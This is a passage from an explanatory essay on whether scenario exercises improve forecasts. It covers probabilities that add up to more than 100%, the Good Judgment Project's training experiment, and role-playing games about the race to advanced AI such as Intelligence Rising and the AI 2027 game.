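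The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence of distortion than the probability totals. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise would have made the experts look more accurate, and two topics are too few to show what usually happens. But a total of 158% is a mistake whatever happens to Canada, because exactly one of the outcomes will occur. Over many such questions, the forecast events would happen much less often than the experts' probabilities implied.

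### When four futures add up to 130%

Suppose a forecaster is estimating how fast AI time horizons will grow over the next two years, using the four tracks from the earlier comparison of scenarios. They first assign the tracks probabilities that add up to 100%. They then spend an hour imagining each future and judge its probability again, without looking at their other answers.

| Growth of time horizons | Before the exercise | Judged separately afterwards | Rescaled |
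|---|---|---|---|
| Double every 12 months | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Double every 7 months | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| Double every 3.6 months | 20% | 35% | 27% |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 130% | 100% |

The usual fix is to divide every probability by the total, here 1.3. The probabilities then add up to 1, but this method assumes that the exercise inflated all of them by the same proportion. In this example, the exercise inflated only the probabilities of the two fastest scenarios. After rescaling, the super-exponential scenario still has three times its original probability, and the two slower scenarios have lower probabilities than before, although the forecaster never changed their mind about them.

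The effect on the forecast can be large. The four tracks multiply time horizons by 4, 11, 102 and 1,380. Average growth is about 95-fold with the original probabilities and about 244-fold with the rescaled ones, while the median stays at 11-fold. The top of an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance of something higher, rises from 102-fold to 1,380-fold. Someone who saw only the wider interval might think the exercise had corrected the forecaster's overconfidence.

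If the forecaster learned something important during those four hours, such as a new measurement of AI's effect on research, the change might be justified. Rescaling treats a change the same way whether it came from evidence or imagination. It therefore helps to write down the probabilities before the exercise and, for each one that changes, ask what new fact, if any, justifies the change.

Preventing the error is better than rescaling the probabilities afterwards. One way is to draw a tree that starts with a broad question and splits each answer into narrower possibilities. A forecaster might give a 25% chance that time horizons will double faster than every seven months, and then a 20% chance that, if so, the doubling time will keep shrinking. The probability of the super-exponential scenario is then 20% of 25%, or 5%, and adding detail can't raise it above 25% unless the forecaster also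 changes the first answer.

Another method is to ask people to divide 100% probability among all possible values of a quantity, instead of asking for a range. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite earlier research in which this produced wider ranges that contained the correct answer more often. But in most of their own experiments, which used predictions such as the results of sports games, the method made people more overconfident.

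Schoemaker suggests that scenarios may help by using one bias to offset another. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely to be entirely true. If a vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem too likely, this could counteract people's habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. But the errors would cancel out only if they were about the same size, which a forecaster usually has no way to check.

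### A randomised test on real forecasts

In the tournament's first year, Mellers and colleagues at the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, the probability training described earlier, or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes, and the researchers scored the forecasters on 85 questions.

Scenario training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. The table shows Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, averaged over people who worked alone, people who saw others' forecasts and people who worked in teams. Lower scores are better. The tournament's scores ran from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions they are twice what the version defined earlier would give.

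| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training reduced the average error by about 9% in the first week but made almost no difference later, possibly because considering more possibilities helps most when there is little news about a question. If so, the training might help with technology forecasts, which people often make years in advance. But the questions tested stayed open for only 102 days on average, so the result may not extend to forecasts for 2030.

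The course also differed from a typical scenario exercise. It taught people to imagine new futures, and Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that it had them consider best and worst cases. But it also taught them to use decision trees, to avoid predicting too much change and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. The last of these warnings addresses the error that Tetlock had found. The experiment can't show whether the benefit came from imagining futures or from the warnings.

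Probability training and scenario training both seem to have improved calibration. All the groups were somewhat overconfident in the first year, and the untrained group was the most overconfident. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the probability training and dropped the scenario training.

### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and decides which AI research to pursue. The teams commit to their choices without knowing the others'. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Research moves up a series of levels towards AI that transforms society as much as farming or the steam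 engine did.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Races between the teams usually made the world less stable, and the team that was behind sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. Theft of AI research was common. Governments tended to react to problems after they had appeared. The best outcomes almost always required early cooperation. In almost every game, the facilitators offered the option of delaying the release of the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, but no team took it.

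These lessons are useful for thinking about what could go wrong, but they don't measure how likely it is. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and later wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe and the United States, so when "China" behaved more cautiously than the American companies, this showed how those players imagined China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and add that players who are confident in a role may still portray it inaccurately.

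The facilitators believe the game changed players' minds about AI. Players often arrived fairly confident about how AI would develop and came to appreciate how uncertain it was, and the game made it easier to discuss very large changes seriously. A forecaster would want such an exercise to improve awareness of uncertainty. But these are the facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after games. A separate study using surveys and interviews was still under way when they published.

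The game's pace makes its effect on forecasts harder to judge. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to the designers' estimates, so players who raised their forecasts after a game in 2020 were probably right to do so. But the game would have raised their forecasts just as much if progress had stalled, so its success depended on the designers' choice of speed.

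The AI Futures Project runs a shorter game based on *AI 2027*, with a later starting point. According to its *About Us* page, it has run the game more than 30 times. Each game takes 8 to 14 people about four hours. Play starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few include a world war.

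The game assumes a very capable AI from the start, so at most it explores what might follow if one existed. Players might easily remember that most games ended with superintelligence and treat this as a sign of how likely it is. Someone who sees a 20% chance that such an AI will exist by April 2027, and an 80% chance that superintelligence would follow if it did, should give superintelligence arising this way a 16% chance. The AI Futures Project says the game has helped its own thinking and many participants have found it helpful, but it does not report forecasts from before and after the games.

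The exercises also feed into published forecasts. According to the project, more than a dozen of them, involving hundreds of people, informed *AI 2027*. If later exercises start from a scenario that drew on earlier ones, their agreement with it is weak evidence that either is right.

A 2024 scenario forecasting workshop came closer to collecting forecasts that someone could score. Participants wrote a five-stage story leading from the present to superintelligence. In groups of three, they then discussed questions such as how they would change their expected date for superintelligence if the first stages of another person's story came true. This question is useful because it makes people say in advance which events would change their minds.

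Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey said the workshop was a good use of their time, and people generally valued the writing more than the discussion. One organiser thought the workshop's main benefit was getting people to do something they had already wanted to do. The survey answers measure satisfaction, which doesn't show whether forecasts improved, since Tetlock's experts might also have enjoyed their exercise even though their forecasts got worse.

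In a later version for a student group, the organisers asked for forecasts of seven AI benchmarks for 31 January 2025. They concluded that seven were too many for the time available and about three would have been better. Scoring those forecasts could have shown how accurate the participants were, but testing whether writing scenarios had helped would also have required forecasts made before the writing or by a similar group that wrote no scenarios. The organisers published neither scores nor such a comparison.

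### When are wider ranges better?

A wider range improves calibration only if the original was too narrow and the new one is not too wide. In Alpert and Raiffa's experiment, ranges that should have contained half the answers contained about a third. If the errors follow a bell curve, making every range about 1.6 times as wide would raise the share to half, while doubling the width would overshoot to 61%. For someone already well calibrated, widening by 1.6 times would raise the share from half to about 71%, making their calibration worse.

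Some people who forecast AI progress have little to gain from widening their intervals overall. In the AI Digest survey, people's intervals were about the right width on average but too narrow for revenue. A scenario exercise about why revenue might grow unusually fast could have helped them, but widening their intervals on every question would probably have made their calibration worse.

The effect of a scenario exercise depends on the direction of forecasters' errors as well as the width of their forecast ranges. Imagining rapid AI progress would probably have improved the superforecasters' forecast for the mathematics gold medal in the 2022 tournament, which was much too low. But their forecast for carbon dioxide removal was much too high, and a vivid scenario about a breakthrough there could have made that error worse. Organisers therefore need some evidence that participants expect too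 little change on a particular question before running an exercise that encourages them to imagine more.
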